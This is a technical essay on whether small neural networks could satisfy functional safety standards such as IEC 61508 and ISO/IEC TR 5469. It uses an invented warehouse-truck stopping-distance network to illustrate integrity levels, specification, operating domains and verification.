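# Deep neural networks in safety functions: which architectures could be simple enough to meet conventional safety properties, and what that would require

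## Safety functions, integrity levels and neural networks

A safety function brings a machine or plant to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a specific hazardous event threatens. Examples include emergency stops, signalling systems that keep trains apart, and systems that shut down a chemical plant. Engineers first built safety functions from hard-wired circuits and later from software as well. Some would now like to use deep neural networks, which get their behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. This is difficult because the standards for safety functions are written for software that people specify, read, trace and test, and most neural networks are too large and opaque for that. A small network, or one with a restricted structure, might still qualify if it can meet the requirements that apply to any safety function.

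IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the basic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable electronic safety systems. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* lists related standards for process plants, nuclear power, machinery, motor drives and cars. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on Part 1 of the next edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the Association expects the release in early 2027.

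### A blade, a cover and a brake

IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. A hazard analysis shows that if the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the system must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how dependable the system must be, based on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputation) and how often somebody lifts the cover. In this example, the system needs to meet safety integrity level 2, the second lowest of four.

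The machine is the *equipment under control*, and its safe state is a stationary blade. The *safety-related system* is everything that must work for the blade to stop: the switch on the cover, the circuit, the contactors (heavy-duty switches that feed the motor), the motor and the brake. The integrity requirement applies to this whole system. A neural network in a safety function would normally be one part of such a system, which could still fail because of a worn brake even if the network worked perfectly.

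*Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. In the guide's example, a sensor that switches off a motor before it overheats provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety.

The blade also has an easy *fallback*, a simpler action that takes over when something more elaborate goes wrong. Here the fallback is to stop. A designer can wire the circuit so that a broken wire also cuts the power. The machine then stops unnecessarily, which loses some production but hurts nobody. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop. This difference matters a great deal for a neural network, because it is much easier to argue that a component is safe if its suspect outputs lead to a harmless stop than if it must always give the right answer.

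### What the integrity levels demand

Safety integrity levels, or SILs, carry numerical targets. There are two sets of them, because safety functions work in different patterns. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives both sets from the 2010 edition:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failures per hour |
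|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

The per-demand column applies when the function acts only on demand and demands come no more than once a year. Intertek's example is a household smoke alarm, whose sensor works all the time although most homes never have a fire. The per-hour column applies when demands come more than once a year, or when the function keeps the equipment safe continuously as part of normal operation. The blade guard falls in the per-hour column even if the operator cleans the machine only once a month. Designers cannot always choose the column, because some machinery standards require high demand or continuous mode.

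Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces IEC text, explains why the units differ. In low demand mode, harm requires a demand and a failure to meet it, so

hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand.

If a hypothetical plant overheats once in ten years and its owner can tolerate one accident in 2,000 years, the safety function may fail on at most (1/2,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.005 of demands, which puts it in SIL 2. This calculation holds only if the safety function fails independently of whatever caused the overheating. When demands are frequent or continuous, a demand soon follows almost any dangerous failure, so IEC treats the failure rate itself as the hazard rate. The upper limit for SIL 2 is then one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about one in 114 years of uninterrupted running.

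The lower ends of the SIL 4 bands are limits on what anyone may claim, and a function that fails less often can still qualify. For a single safety-related system of this kind, IEC 61508 allows no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that the standard defines the per-demand figure as *unavailability*, the probability that a system is unable to act when a demand comes. This definition suits failures such as a seized valve. But on a strict reading, software that is always running could have zero unavailability and still be dangerous because it sometimes computes the wrong answer. This applies to neural networks, which nearly always produce an output, though the output may be wrong. The chapter finds that the per-hour figure avoids this problem because it corresponds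 directly to a rate of failure events.

### Random and systematic failures

A contactor may weld shut after years of use, and nobody can predict which one will fail or when. This is a *random hardware failure*. The machinery specification IEC TS 63394 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) defines it as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. Contactors of one type tend to degrade in similar ways, so their manufacturer can count failures and quote a rate.

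A *systematic failure* has a definite cause in the specification, design, manufacture or operating procedures, and only a change to that cause removes it. Suppose the programmer of the blade guard typed 50 mm instead of the required 5 mm. Every copy of the machine then has the fault from its first day and will fail in the same circumstances. An identical backup controller would not prevent the failure, because it too would respond only at 50 mm.

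Software has only systematic failures. As Risktec's *An introduction to safety-critical software* explains, it does not wear out. (The memory chip that holds it can fail at random, but that is a hardware failure.) Statistics still have a place in judging software, according to the chapter on Bernoulli and Poisson processes, though people sometimes infer otherwise. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but when that input turns up may well be a matter of chance, so the failures can have a rate.

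IEC 61508 nonetheless bases its software requirements mainly on how the software is developed. According to the introduction to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), in general nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failures, but a developer who has met all the standard's requirements may claim the target in the table. The standard therefore grades techniques for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing, with more rigour at each higher SIL. An element developed in this way has a *systematic capability*, a grade of confidence that it is sufficiently free of systematic faults for a function at a given SIL. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) describes this capability as non-numerical and notes that the standard deliberately omits probabilities of systematic failure.

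Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, objects that there is no technical link between the recommended techniques and the failure rates in the table. The paper describes a real project whose developers followed a process suitable for SIL 1 and wrote 200,000 lines of new code. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began, and from this derived a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 in the per-hour column requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst case was probably pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to demonstrate SIL 1. Other safeguards around the equipment compensated for the shortfall.

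This is a single project, but the objection does not depend on it. The number of faults tends to grow with the size of the program, so one set of techniques cannot deliver the same failure rate for programs of every size. For a program of only 10,000 lines developed with the same process, Bishop expected about 0.05 dangerous faults to remain, few enough for SIL 1 given 10,000 hours of testing. This is a good argument for small programs, but it does not transfer directly to neural networks, because the code that runs a network can be very short while the faults that matter are in its parameters.

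### What a neural network computes

A *feedforward network* passes numbers in one direction, from its inputs through one or more hidden layers to its output. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant (its *bias*) to get a total z, and then applies a simple function to z. In a *ReLU network* that function is max(0, z), so the unit outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A deep network has several hidden layers, but one is enough to show how it works.

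Consider an invented example, a driverless warehouse truck that needs to know how much room it requires to stop. The inputs are its speed v in metres per second, its load m in tonnes and the downhill slope s in per cent. An illustrative network with two hidden units might be:

h₁ = max(0, v + 0.4m + 0.1s − 1)

h₂ = max(0, v + 0.2m + 0.1s − 3)

stopping distance in metres = 0.8h₁ + 1.5h₂ + 0.2

At 2 m/s with half a tonne on a 3 per cent slope, h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0, so the estimate is 1.4 m. At 3 m/s, h₁ is 2.5 and h₂ is 0.4, and the estimate rises to 2.8 m. Running the calculation with fixed weights is called *inference*.

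*Training* is the process that finds the weights and biases, eleven numbers here. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them, example by example, to reduce the error. Suppose a truck under the first set of conditions took 1.7 m to stop, so the network's answer is 0.3 m too short. The training program calculates how the squared error would change with each parameter and moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces it. For the weight of 0.8, the slope of the squared error is 2 × (−0.3) × 1.5 = −0.9, so with a step size of 0.01 the weight becomes 0.809. For the weight of 1.5, the slope is zero because h₂ was zero, so that weight does not change.

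If the training data contained only stops at 2 m/s or less, with that load and slope, training would never adjust the second unit. It would still have its initial values above 2.6 m/s, where it contributes to every estimate. Rare cases are often the ones that matter for a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warns that a model is wrong where its training data leave out important cases, and that adding many common cases can steer it away from rare but real ones.

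### A fixed function that nobody wrote

Once training is over, the developer can freeze the parameters. The network then does ordinary arithmetic and usually gives the same output for the same inputs. Outputs can still vary if the network draws random numbers during inference, or if a parallel processor adds numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits. A developer can avoid both. A frozen network may still seem erratic in a complicated environment, where people don't notice tiny differences between inputs, but its mistakes are systematic failures in the standard's sense. For example, if it underestimates the stopping distance for one combination of speed, load and slope, it will do so every time in every truck that uses it.

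The main obstacle is therefore that nobody derived the parameters from requirements, rather than unpredictability in the ordinary sense. In the blade guard's program, a reviewer can find the figure 50, compare it with the 5 in the specification and see the fault. The truck's requirements don't mention a weight of 0.4 on the load, so a reviewer has nothing to compare it with. The only explanation for that weight is that it helped to reduce the error on the training data.

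TR 5469 separates the two parts of the problem. The code that multiplies and adds is like any other software, and existing methods can deal with it. The parameters hold what is specific to the application, and there the answer depends on how people arrived at them and whether anyone can check them. If engineers set them by hand from knowledge of the application, the existing standards can apply. If a training program produced them, people can sometimes analyse and verify them afterwards, and in some cases the existing standards can then apply again. Often, and particularly with neural networks, the parameters are too complex for that. (The report's technology classes turn on this distinction.)

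The truck network is small enough to inspect completely. For any real load, both of its units are off, both are on, or only the first is on, so the whole network amounts to three linear formulas. When only the first unit is on, for example, the distance is 0.8v + 0.32m + 0.08s − 0.6. An engineer could check each formula against the physics of braking in an afternoon. A network with the same three inputs but a single hidden layer of 100 units can divide the input space into as many as 166,751 regions, each potentially with its own formula. That is too many for a person to check one by one, although a computer may be able to.

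Any such check holds only while the parameters stay fixed. In *online learning*, a system keeps adjusting its parameters in service, so its behaviour moves away from what its developers tested. The example classification in TR 5469 therefore allows online learning only where the AI has no effect on the safety function. Software reliability analysis likewise treats a program with a changed design as a new item, so the old program's record of failure-free operation does not apply to it. Developers can still collect data from the field, retrain the network offline and assess the new version before it goes into any machine.

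## Deciding whether existing safety standards can apply

A developer who wants to put the truck's stopping-distance network into a safety function has to find out which rules apply. The mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some prohibit it. TR 5469 gives the fullest guidance on how they might apply. It is a technical report that offers information and examples rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts uses of AI by how close the AI is to the safety function, and by whether anyone knows how to show that it has the properties a safety function needs.

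### Usage levels and technology classes

Closeness to the safety function gives a *usage level*, from A to D. The state of the available methods gives a *technology class*. An AI technology belongs to Class I if developers can build and review it with existing functional safety standards. In Class II those standards are not enough, but developers can identify further methods that close the gap. In Class III they cannot. TR 5469 combines the two scales as follows:

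| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, which can make automated decisions with it | Existing standards | Existing standards plus added requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus added requirements | No adequate methods known |
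| B1 | Development only, for a function that can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus added requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Development only, without automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus added requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards plus added requirements | No adequate methods known |
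| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The truck's network is at level A1 if the truck brakes on the network's estimate without human confirmation. A network that only monitored the brakes for wear would be at A2, although a diagnostic can matter as much as the function it checks if safety depends on the diagnostic. If a network generated a table of stopping distances during development and only the table were installed in the truck, the level would be B1.

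Level C is easy to overlook. A route planner that sends trucks down steeper aisles is not part of the braking function, but it may change how often that function has to act. For a safety function in low demand mode, doubling the number of demands doubles the hazard rate. Level D requires separation, for example by a hypervisor, which keeps programs on the same computer from interfering with one another.

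The table has five Class II entries from A1 to C, but they all have the same wording, and developers have to work out the added requirements for each case. Neither scale includes the SIL, so a Class II network in a SIL 1 function falls in the same cell as one in a SIL 3 function. An annex on verification does grade some methods, but by low, middle and high requirements rather than by SIL. For robustness, the low grade includes cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest. The middle grade adds training on deliberately difficult inputs, and the high grade adds calculating how large a disturbance the network can tolerate before its answer changes.

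The classes apply to each *technology element* of a product, such as the model, the software library that does the arithmetic or the compiler that produces the machine code, so a single product can contain several classes. Libraries and compilers can usually go through an ordinary review and count as Class I. A deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

### When learned parameters can count as Class I

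The model's class depends mostly on its parameters. Under Clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469, parameters can be in Class I if engineers set them by hand, as they often can for simple models such as linear functions, or if people analyse and verify them after training. Alternatively, engineers can extract knowledge from the parameters, add it to general engineering knowledge, and use both to develop the next system.

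The truck's network shows how extraction could work. When both of its hidden units are on, it computes the stopping distance as 2.3v + 0.62m + 0.23s − 5.1. An engineer could check this formula against brake tests, correct the coefficients and write it into an ordinary program, which would replace the network in the finished truck.

Neural networks often fail this test because their parameters need not correspond to the way people reason. But the clause does not exclude neural networks as such, so one simple enough to analyse and verify could in principle count as Class I. The argument for using small networks under existing standards starts from this passage.

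Which networks the passage covers depends on whether a person must understand the parameters. Trained parameters qualify if people have "analysed and verified" them, but not if they are too complex to be "understood, analysed and verified". If understanding is necessary, the truck's network qualifies because an engineer can read its three formulas, but a network with 100 hidden units and up to 166,751 formulas does not. If analysis and verification are enough, the larger network might qualify too, because a computer could check every region. TR 5469 doesn't make clear which reading is correct. Safety engineers already rely on tools whose work they could never repeat by hand, which supports the looser reading. But the clause explains the problem with networks in terms of human understanding, so a developer should expect an assessor to apply the stricter one.

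Reading the parameters can also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. In the formula above, each extra metre per second adds 2.3 m to the estimate, whatever the speed. Real braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so above some speed the estimate must be too short. This matters only if the truck can go that fast.

A neural network is easiest to reconcile with functional safety where people already understand the science connecting its inputs to its outputs, as they do for braking. But people often turn to machine learning because no scientific model exists, and those cases are the hardest. A difficulty with the Class I route is that engineers who know the physics well enough to check a network could often program the physics directly. A network is most useful on that route when a trusted calculation exists but is too slow or too large to run in the machine.

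### Which software techniques carry over

If a network counted as Class I, its developers would follow Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software. Annex A of TR 5469 comments on how each technique in Part 3 applies to AI. A note restricts the annex to Class I elements, although many of the comments concern models that would hardly qualify.

Techniques for controlling timing and memory, such as a guaranteed maximum cycle time, worst-case execution time analysis and static allocation (reserving a program's resources in advance), apply easily to neural networks. A feedforward network suits them better than much ordinary software. The truck's network performs the same eight multiplications, eight additions and two comparisons with zero for every input, and its eleven four-byte parameters occupy 44 bytes. By contrast, a program with many loops and branches can take far longer on some inputs than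 on others, and its slowest path may be hard to find.

Traceability still applies to the architecture. It means linking each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and each part back to a requirement. For example, a developer can record that the network has three inputs because the requirements mention speed, load and slope. Change control also applies, and the annex adds that developers should plan for events that could force a new version, such as an anomaly in service.

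Vague requirements can be an obstacle. "Detect all pedestrians", for example, leaves unclear whether a person in a wheelchair counts. The annex contrasts this with existing standards for sensors that detect people, which require, for instance, that a certain number of pixels or measurements return a value within a stated tolerance. That requirement is the same whether or not the software is a neural network. The truck's requirement is of this kind, because it concerns a distance in metres.

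Coding standards are a poor fit for the model. They limit features such as pointers and recursion, which can make a program hard to follow. A list of weights contains neither, so it can satisfy every such rule and still be wrong. The tools for training networks are usually off-the-shelf software that nobody has certified for safety work, but developers may find a certified tool for converting the finished model into running code.

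Testers can still measure code coverage for a neural network, but it shows little about how thoroughly they have tested the network. Part 3 includes techniques in which tests execute every statement in a program and take every branch both ways. A programmer could write the truck's network as a loop that processes each hidden unit in turn and replaces a negative total with zero. In a single test at 2 m/s with half a tonne on a 3 per cent slope, one hidden unit is on and the other is off, so the test executes every statement and takes the branch both ways. The same loop could run a network with a million parameters, and one test would probably give complete coverage there too. The annex accepts these measures for the code that describes a model, but cautions that they are less expressive than in traditional code and that the input space can be hard to cover.

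Some formal proof is possible, but hardly for a whole AI application, because there is too much executable code. This reason largely does not apply to a small network.

### Size without a limit

Part 3 also recommends limits on the size and complexity of software modules. Annex A replaces lines of code with counts of nodes (the units), connections and layers, and complexity with some combination of size and the way the layers connect. It gives no limits. (Part 3's own "parameter number limit" concerns the values passed to a subprogram, and has nothing to do with weights.)

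A limit on units would be hard to choose. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLU units, the number of regions is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 100 units this gives:

| Inputs | Parameters | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 101 |
| 3 | 501 | 166,751 |
| 10 | 1,201 | about 19 trillion |

Every row has the same number of units, and the number of parameters grows only fourfold. The region counts are upper bounds, so a trained network may have fewer regions, but the number of inputs clearly matters as much as the number of units. A useful limit would have to be based on what people or tools can analyse. Developers can also compress a network after training, and TR 5469 discusses methods for this.

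### An odd entry on stateless design

Part 3 recommends stateless or limited-state design, in which a program keeps little or no data between calculations. Annex A comments that this is "not appropriate" for AI but gives no reason, and the comment looks wrong for the networks most likely to qualify.

A feedforward network with frozen parameters keeps no state. The truck's network calculates each estimate only from the current speed, load and slope. Its frozen parameters are constants, like the 5 mm limit in the blade guard's program, so they don't count as state either. The entry would make sense for a *recurrent network*, which feeds some of its results into its next calculation, or for a network that keeps learning in service.

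Statelessness makes testing much easier. If each of the three inputs can take 100 values, there are a million cases to consider. If the result also depended on the previous set of inputs, there would be a million million. Failures in a stateless program are also easy to reproduce, because only the inputs at that moment are needed. Developers of feedforward networks should therefore claim this property and explain to the assessor why they depart from the comment. They also need to check the surrounding software, because if it gives the network an average of the last ten speed readings, the system as a whole has a memory.

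### Seven properties to look for

A technique that makes little sense for a network may have a purpose that the network can meet in another way. In TR 5469, Class I depends on identifying the required properties and the methods that achieve them from existing standards. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 likewise has an annex on the properties that give software its systematic capability. Sorting the Part 3 techniques by purpose, and adding determinism, gives a checklist of seven properties:

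| Property | Meaning | Related techniques | The truck's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiable | People can state what output is correct, and for which inputs | Safety requirements specification | Yes, given a trusted formula or good brake tests |
| Deterministic | The same inputs always give the same output | Stateless or limited-state design | Yes, with frozen parameters and a fixed order of arithmetic |
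| Traceable | Each requirement leads to a part of the design and to evidence | Forward and backward traceability | The architecture is, but single weights are not |
| Analysable | People or tools can work out the behaviour without running every case | Static analysis, formal proof, limits on size | Yes, as three linear formulas |
| Bounded in time and memory | Nobody has to guess the longest running time or the memory needed | Execution time analysis, static allocation | Yes, with 18 operations and 44 bytes of parameters |
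| Testable | Tests can represent real use, and have clear pass criteria | Black-box and probabilistic testing | Yes, but code coverage is little help |
| Tolerant of faults | A fault leads to a safe state | Error-detecting codes, monitors, graceful degradation | Not on its own |

The network meets most of these because it is small and its task is simple. Fault tolerance must come largely from the system around it. Suppose a memory fault flips the sign of the weight 0.8. Under the conditions in the coverage example, the estimate changes from 1.4 m to −1.0 m. A range check would catch the negative distance but miss a smaller error that turned 1.4 m into 1.2 m. An error-detecting code on the stored parameters could catch both.

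### Two worked examples, both in Class II

Annex B of TR 5469 applies the classification to two systems that use a neural network to process camera images. One is a car whose network helps detect what is on the road. A separate protection layer can make the car brake or stop. The other is a warehouse robot that carries materials. Its network turns the images into a *depth image*, which gives the distance to whatever appears at each point. Ordinary software converts this into a three-dimensional view, checks for a safety violation and, if it finds one, sends the motor a protective stop signal. The robot's other safety functions, such as its emergency stop and speed limit, don't use machine learning.

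Both networks are at usage level A1 and in Class II, by the same reasoning. The first step is to choose the properties that matter, such as robustness to small changes in the image, and follow them through three stages: acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. The next step is to identify methods and acceptance criteria for each property, which support an overall argument that the risk is acceptable. Because suitable methods exist, the networks are in Class II rather than Class III.

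Annex B gives details for only one property in each system. For the car, this is specifiability, and the question is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. The annex addresses this with a specification for the data, which covers topics such as weather, road types and partly hidden objects. It includes an example of labelling in which two people independently mark each image and a third person marks a random tenth of them. These precautions are sensible, but they don't define the correct output for an image that nobody has labelled.

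For the robot, the property discussed in detail is verifiability. Developers have to define a correct output, choose the range of inputs to evaluate, relate the network's performance to existing standards for safety sensors, and decide in advance the conditions for ending verification. This is closer to conventional practice because people can measure the true distance to an object and compare it with the network's estimate.

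Neither example includes a SIL, a numerical threshold or a test result. The Class II label is based on the existence of suitable methods, and neither example shows that those methods reduce the risk enough. A developer whose system is in Class II still has to show that.

The robot's design is worth copying for smaller networks too. Its network only estimates distances, and ordinary software decides whether to stop. The truck's network could likewise estimate the stopping distance, while a conventional program compares it with the clear distance ahead and applies the brake. Only the estimate would then need AI-specific evidence. By Annex B's reasoning, the estimate would be at least Class II, and it could reasonably be Class I because an engineer can read and check all three formulas.

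### Where the rules stand

The distinction between the classes will matter more when the next edition of IEC 61508 comes out, because it is due to refer to them. IEC closed the final votes on Parts 1 and 3 in November 2026, but both parts were still in development afterwards, so the 2010 edition still applies.

The drafts that national committees voted on in 2025 differ on what the new edition covers. In IEC's draft of Part 1, the standard applies by itself to Class I software, and together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 to Class II software. The draft mentions Class III only in a note on hardware, which states that the SIL concept can apply to a computer that runs Class III software, even though the standard does not cover the software itself.

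The corresponding sentence in IEC's draft of Part 3 is garbled. It begins by applying Part 3 to Class I and then names Classes II and III without a verb. It could mean that Part 3 applies to all three classes, or the words "does not apply to" may have dropped out, so that Part 3 covers only Class I. The correct reading determines whether the software requirements apply to a Class II network. The Part 1 wording is the most coherent, since a standard made up of methods can hardly cover a class for which no adequate methods are known. The published summaries of the final texts do not resolve the ambiguity. IEC's summary of Part 1 mentions a clarification on AI without giving its wording, and the summary of Part 3 does not mention the classes.

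Several other changes in Part 3 could affect networks of any class. IEC lists new requirements for offline support tools, which may well include training software, and for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken what already worked. Each retrained network would need regression testing. The new edition also clarifies the requirements on formal methods and refers to IEC's 2024 technical specification on using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software.

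Small networks are unlikely to qualify for the exemptions from some requirements that IEC's draft of Part 1 allows for *low complexity* systems. These exemptions require dependable field experience that gives confidence in the system's integrity, and a newly trained network has none.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, on which Class II would depend, is unfinished. Its three parts will contain requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the requirements are for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. They cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI as a development tool. ISO and IEC closed the comment period on a draft of the examples in April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first with the Part 1 wording intact, developers of Class II systems will have to follow requirements that have not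 yet been published.

ISO published a separate document for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), covers the whole life of an AI system, including safety requirements, data, testing, and monitoring on the road. One annex examines where ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, falls short for machine learning, much as Annex A of TR 5469 does for Part 3.

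Aviation's standard for machine learning has not yet been published. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on AI since 2019. Its main document, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, covers aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting material and use cases to follow in June 2027.

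## Specifying the function and its operating domain

Assessing a network under any of these standards requires a statement of what the network should compute. Developers of conventional software write that statement first. In machine learning, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the choice of training data and *loss function* (the measure of error that training reduces) replaces it. The requirements are then implicit in thousands of examples, so a reviewer has no individual statements to trace or test. A vague specification can also make the tolerable level of risk unclear, because the definition of the safety function depends on the specification.

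The specification often matters more than the size of the network. A network with ten parameters that rated how dangerous a warehouse aisle looked would be easy to understand, but nobody could say which of its ratings were wrong. Engineers were able to check the outputs of a network with about 600,000 parameters at 120 million points because they had a table of correct answers.

### Functions with and without a reference

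Engineers can calculate the truck's stopping distance from a few physical quantities, using the mechanics of braking. They can then check the network against this calculation, which serves as a *reference function*: a trusted formula, table or simulation that gives the correct answer. Requirements can take the form that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes as typical: if the inputs meet one condition, the output must meet another. For example, if the speed is between 0 and 4 m/s, the network's estimate must be at least the reference distance.

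Detecting any pedestrian in an image has no such reference. The inputs are pixel values, and somebody would have to define which combinations of them show a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that, in most cases, even the inputs a network will receive in service have no precise mathematical definition. The usual approximation is to take a small region around each training example, so a scene unlike any of those examples falls outside the specification.

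A function can be hard to specify even when its inputs are physical quantities. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, which no on-board sensor measures. The inputs are 14 flight parameters with known ranges, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. No obvious formula connects them to the weight, so the developers could not state the correct output for a given input. Instead, they specified statistical requirements, for example that the average error on test data kept apart from training must be less than 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight. That would still allow one estimate in four to be wrong by 10 per cent if the rest were exact. A limit on the average error may be good enough for scheduling maintenance,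 one of the intended uses, but it is a weak requirement where a single bad estimate can injure somebody.

### The stopping-distance estimator

For the truck, which is an invented example throughout, an exact specification is possible. Suppose that it has a mass of 1.5 tonnes when empty, and that its brakes exert a force of 4.5 kilonewtons, starting 0.35 seconds after the command. Gravity works against the brakes on a slope so, with v, m and s for speed, load and slope as before, the deceleration in metres per second squared is

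a = 4.5/(1.5 + m) − 0.098s

and the reference stopping distance in metres is

D = 0.35v + v²/(2a).

The first term is the distance the truck covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 2 m/s with half a tonne on a 3 per cent slope, a is 1.96 and D is 1.72 m.

The *operating domain* is the set of inputs and conditions for which the developers make their safety claim. Here it covers speeds from 0 to 4 m/s, loads from 0 to 1 tonne and downhill slopes from 0 to 5 per cent. The program divides each input by its upper limit, so that the network receives three numbers between 0 and 1: x₁ = v/4, x₂ = m and x₃ = s/5. In these terms

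D = 1.4x₁ + 8x₁²/a, with a = 4.5/(1.5 + x₂) − 0.49x₃.

Scaling keeps inputs with large values from dominating training. The scaling limits should come from the specification or the sensors, as they do in the helicopter project, not from the largest values in the training data.

The network's estimate N must satisfy D ≤ N ≤ D + 0.5 everywhere in the domain. No underestimate is allowed, because it could cause a collision. An overestimate only delays the truck by making it brake early. An upper limit is still needed because D never exceeds 7.5 m in this domain, so a network that always output 8 m would otherwise pass.

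The truck's two-unit network fails this requirement. It estimates 1.4 m where D is 1.72 m, and 5.9 m instead of 7.5 m when all three inputs are at their upper limits. A usable estimator would need further training and perhaps more units.

### Requirements that someone can check

The complete specification has five parts:

| Requirement | For the truck |
|---|---|
| Input range | Speed 0–4 m/s, load 0–1 tonne, downhill slope 0–5 per cent, each scaled to 0–1 |
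| Output range | 0 to 8 m |
| Direction of change | The estimate never falls when speed, load or slope rises |
| Maximum error | Never below D, and never more than 0.5 m above it |
| Outside the domain | The program marks the estimate as invalid and the truck brakes |

A system can enforce an output range by clamping values outside it or by rejecting them. Valot and colleagues use a *clamp*, a final layer that replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. This protects the software that receives the output, but it can hide a fault. If a corrupted network computed −40 m for the truck, a clamp would turn that into 0 m, which looks valid but is dangerously short. The truck's program should therefore reject impossible values.

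Specifying the direction of change is useful even when there is already a limit on the error, because it extends a check at separate points to everything between them. Suppose that with half a tonne on a 3 per cent slope, the estimate at 2 m/s is 1.87 m, which is enough to cover the reference of 1.86 m at 2.1 m/s. If the estimate never falls as the speed rises, it cannot be too short at any speed in between.

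*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) uses this argument to train networks that provably never fall below a reference. One application it names is the braking distance of an autonomous vehicle. The guarantee reduces accuracy, because the estimate at each point has to be at least as high as the reference at the next. In the paper's industrial example, a network approximates a slow aircraft simulation with six inputs. A network trained only for accuracy had a root-mean-square error of 3.3, but its estimate was too low at 35 per cent of the test points. The guaranteed network was never too low, and its error was 309, which was acceptable in that application. Adding a flat 300 to every training target gave almost the same error and also passed every test, but without a proof. The truck's margin of 0.5 m would likewise have to leave room for the error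 added by the chosen method of proof.

The last row of the table is easy to forget because a network produces a number for any input, including one outside the domain. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes the output for such inputs as unintended behaviour and expects applicants to write requirements that address it. The helicopter estimator has a validity flag that is true only inside the domain. Its developers can also make the domain narrower than the range of the sensors, for example to exclude regions where they have little data or the network performs badly.

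For the truck, the right response depends on which limit an input crosses. An uphill slope is outside the domain, but the program can safely enter zero for the slope, since a truck stops sooner uphill than on the level. A speed of 4.5 m/s is above the limit of 4 m/s, and entering 4 would make the estimated stopping distance too short, so the truck has to brake without using the estimate.

Some conditions that define the operating domain may not be among the inputs. The formula for D assumes full braking force. If an oily floor reduced that force by a quarter, the truck in the first example would need about 2.1 m to stop instead of 1.7 m, but the speed, load and slope inputs would be the same. The specification should therefore require a clean floor and well-maintained brakes, and name who is responsible for them. It should also include sensor errors. If the speed sensor can read 0.1 m/s too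 low, the calculated distance can be 0.34 m too short, so the program should add 0.1 m/s to the reading before calculating the distance.

This is manageable for a truck with three inputs. For larger systems, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes defining the domain and tracing it from the whole system down to the network as a key remaining challenge under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance.

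### Why use a network at all?

A function that developers can specify this completely may not need a network. The truck's function does not need one, because the reference takes two lines of code and it would be better to program D directly. A table would also work. With 100 values for each input, it would have a million entries and, at four bytes per entry, take up 4 megabytes.

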